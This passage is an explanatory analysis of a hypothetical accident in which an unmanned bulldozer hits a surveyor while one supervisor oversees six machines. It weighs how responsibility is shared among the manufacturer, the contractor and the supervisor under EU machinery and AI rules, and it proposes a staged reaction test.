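Suppose a surveyor on a European site in late 2027 walks out from behind a spoil heap, and an unmanned bulldozer made that year hits him four seconds later. The bulldozer's supervisor, who was also responsible for five other machines, never pressed stop. The heap hid part of the bulldozer's working area from the camera.

With the delays and braking assumed earlier, stopping the bulldozer takes 3.6 seconds if she is already looking at the right screen, which leaves 0.4 seconds to spare. If she divided her attention equally between six screens, she had a one in six chance of looking at this one when he appeared.

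A recording of the accident could still make her look negligent, because it would show a man in plain sight for four seconds and no command from the office. Elish warns about this situation. The investigators should therefore also recover what the other five screens showed, which alerts were open and how late each picture arrived. The AI requirements due in 2028 must reflect the AI Act's rule on keeping logs, which may help, but a contractor can save this information now.

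It is fairer to judge each party by the decisions it had time to make:

| Who | Decision | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whether the bulldozer could detect the surveyor and stop by itself | Months |
| Contractor | Whether to give one person six machines, leave the heap there and let the surveyor in | Hours or days |
| Supervisor | Whether to keep the bulldozer running with part of its area hidden | Minutes or longer, if she had the authority to stop it |
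| Supervisor | Whether to press stop after he appeared | 0.4 seconds to spare |

The investigators should begin with the manufacturer. If its risk assessment relied on the supervisor to prevent this collision, the design probably breached the Machinery Regulation, because the control system has to perform the safety functions by itself. The regulation also required the machine to alert the supervisor to the danger and provide a complete view of the working area. If the contractor had converted the bulldozer with a kit, the contractor might have some of these duties.

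The manufacturer has a good defence if its instructions required a fenced zone and the contractor left a gap in the fence. Responsibility would then shift towards the contractor, which also decided how many machines the supervisor oversaw and where the heap stood. Both companies may be at fault, since the gap doesn't excuse the manufacturer if its detector failed to work as specified. How they share any compensation depends on national law and their contract.

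The supervisor's responsibility depends mostly on what happened before the four seconds. If she had switched off the detector's alarm because it annoyed her, she would bear real responsibility. She would bear some responsibility if she had noticed the hidden area an hour earlier, had clear authority to stop the bulldozer and let it run anyway. If she had reported the heap and a manager had told her to carry on, most of that responsibility would move to the manager.

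Investigators can test whether a trained supervisor could have stopped the bulldozer in the last four seconds. They could stage the same approach with a dummy, the same heap and six machines, and put 20 other trained supervisors at the desk without telling them when it will happen. If 18 of them fail to stop the bulldozer in time, blaming the supervisor who was on duty would be unjust and would leave the next surveyor in the same danger.
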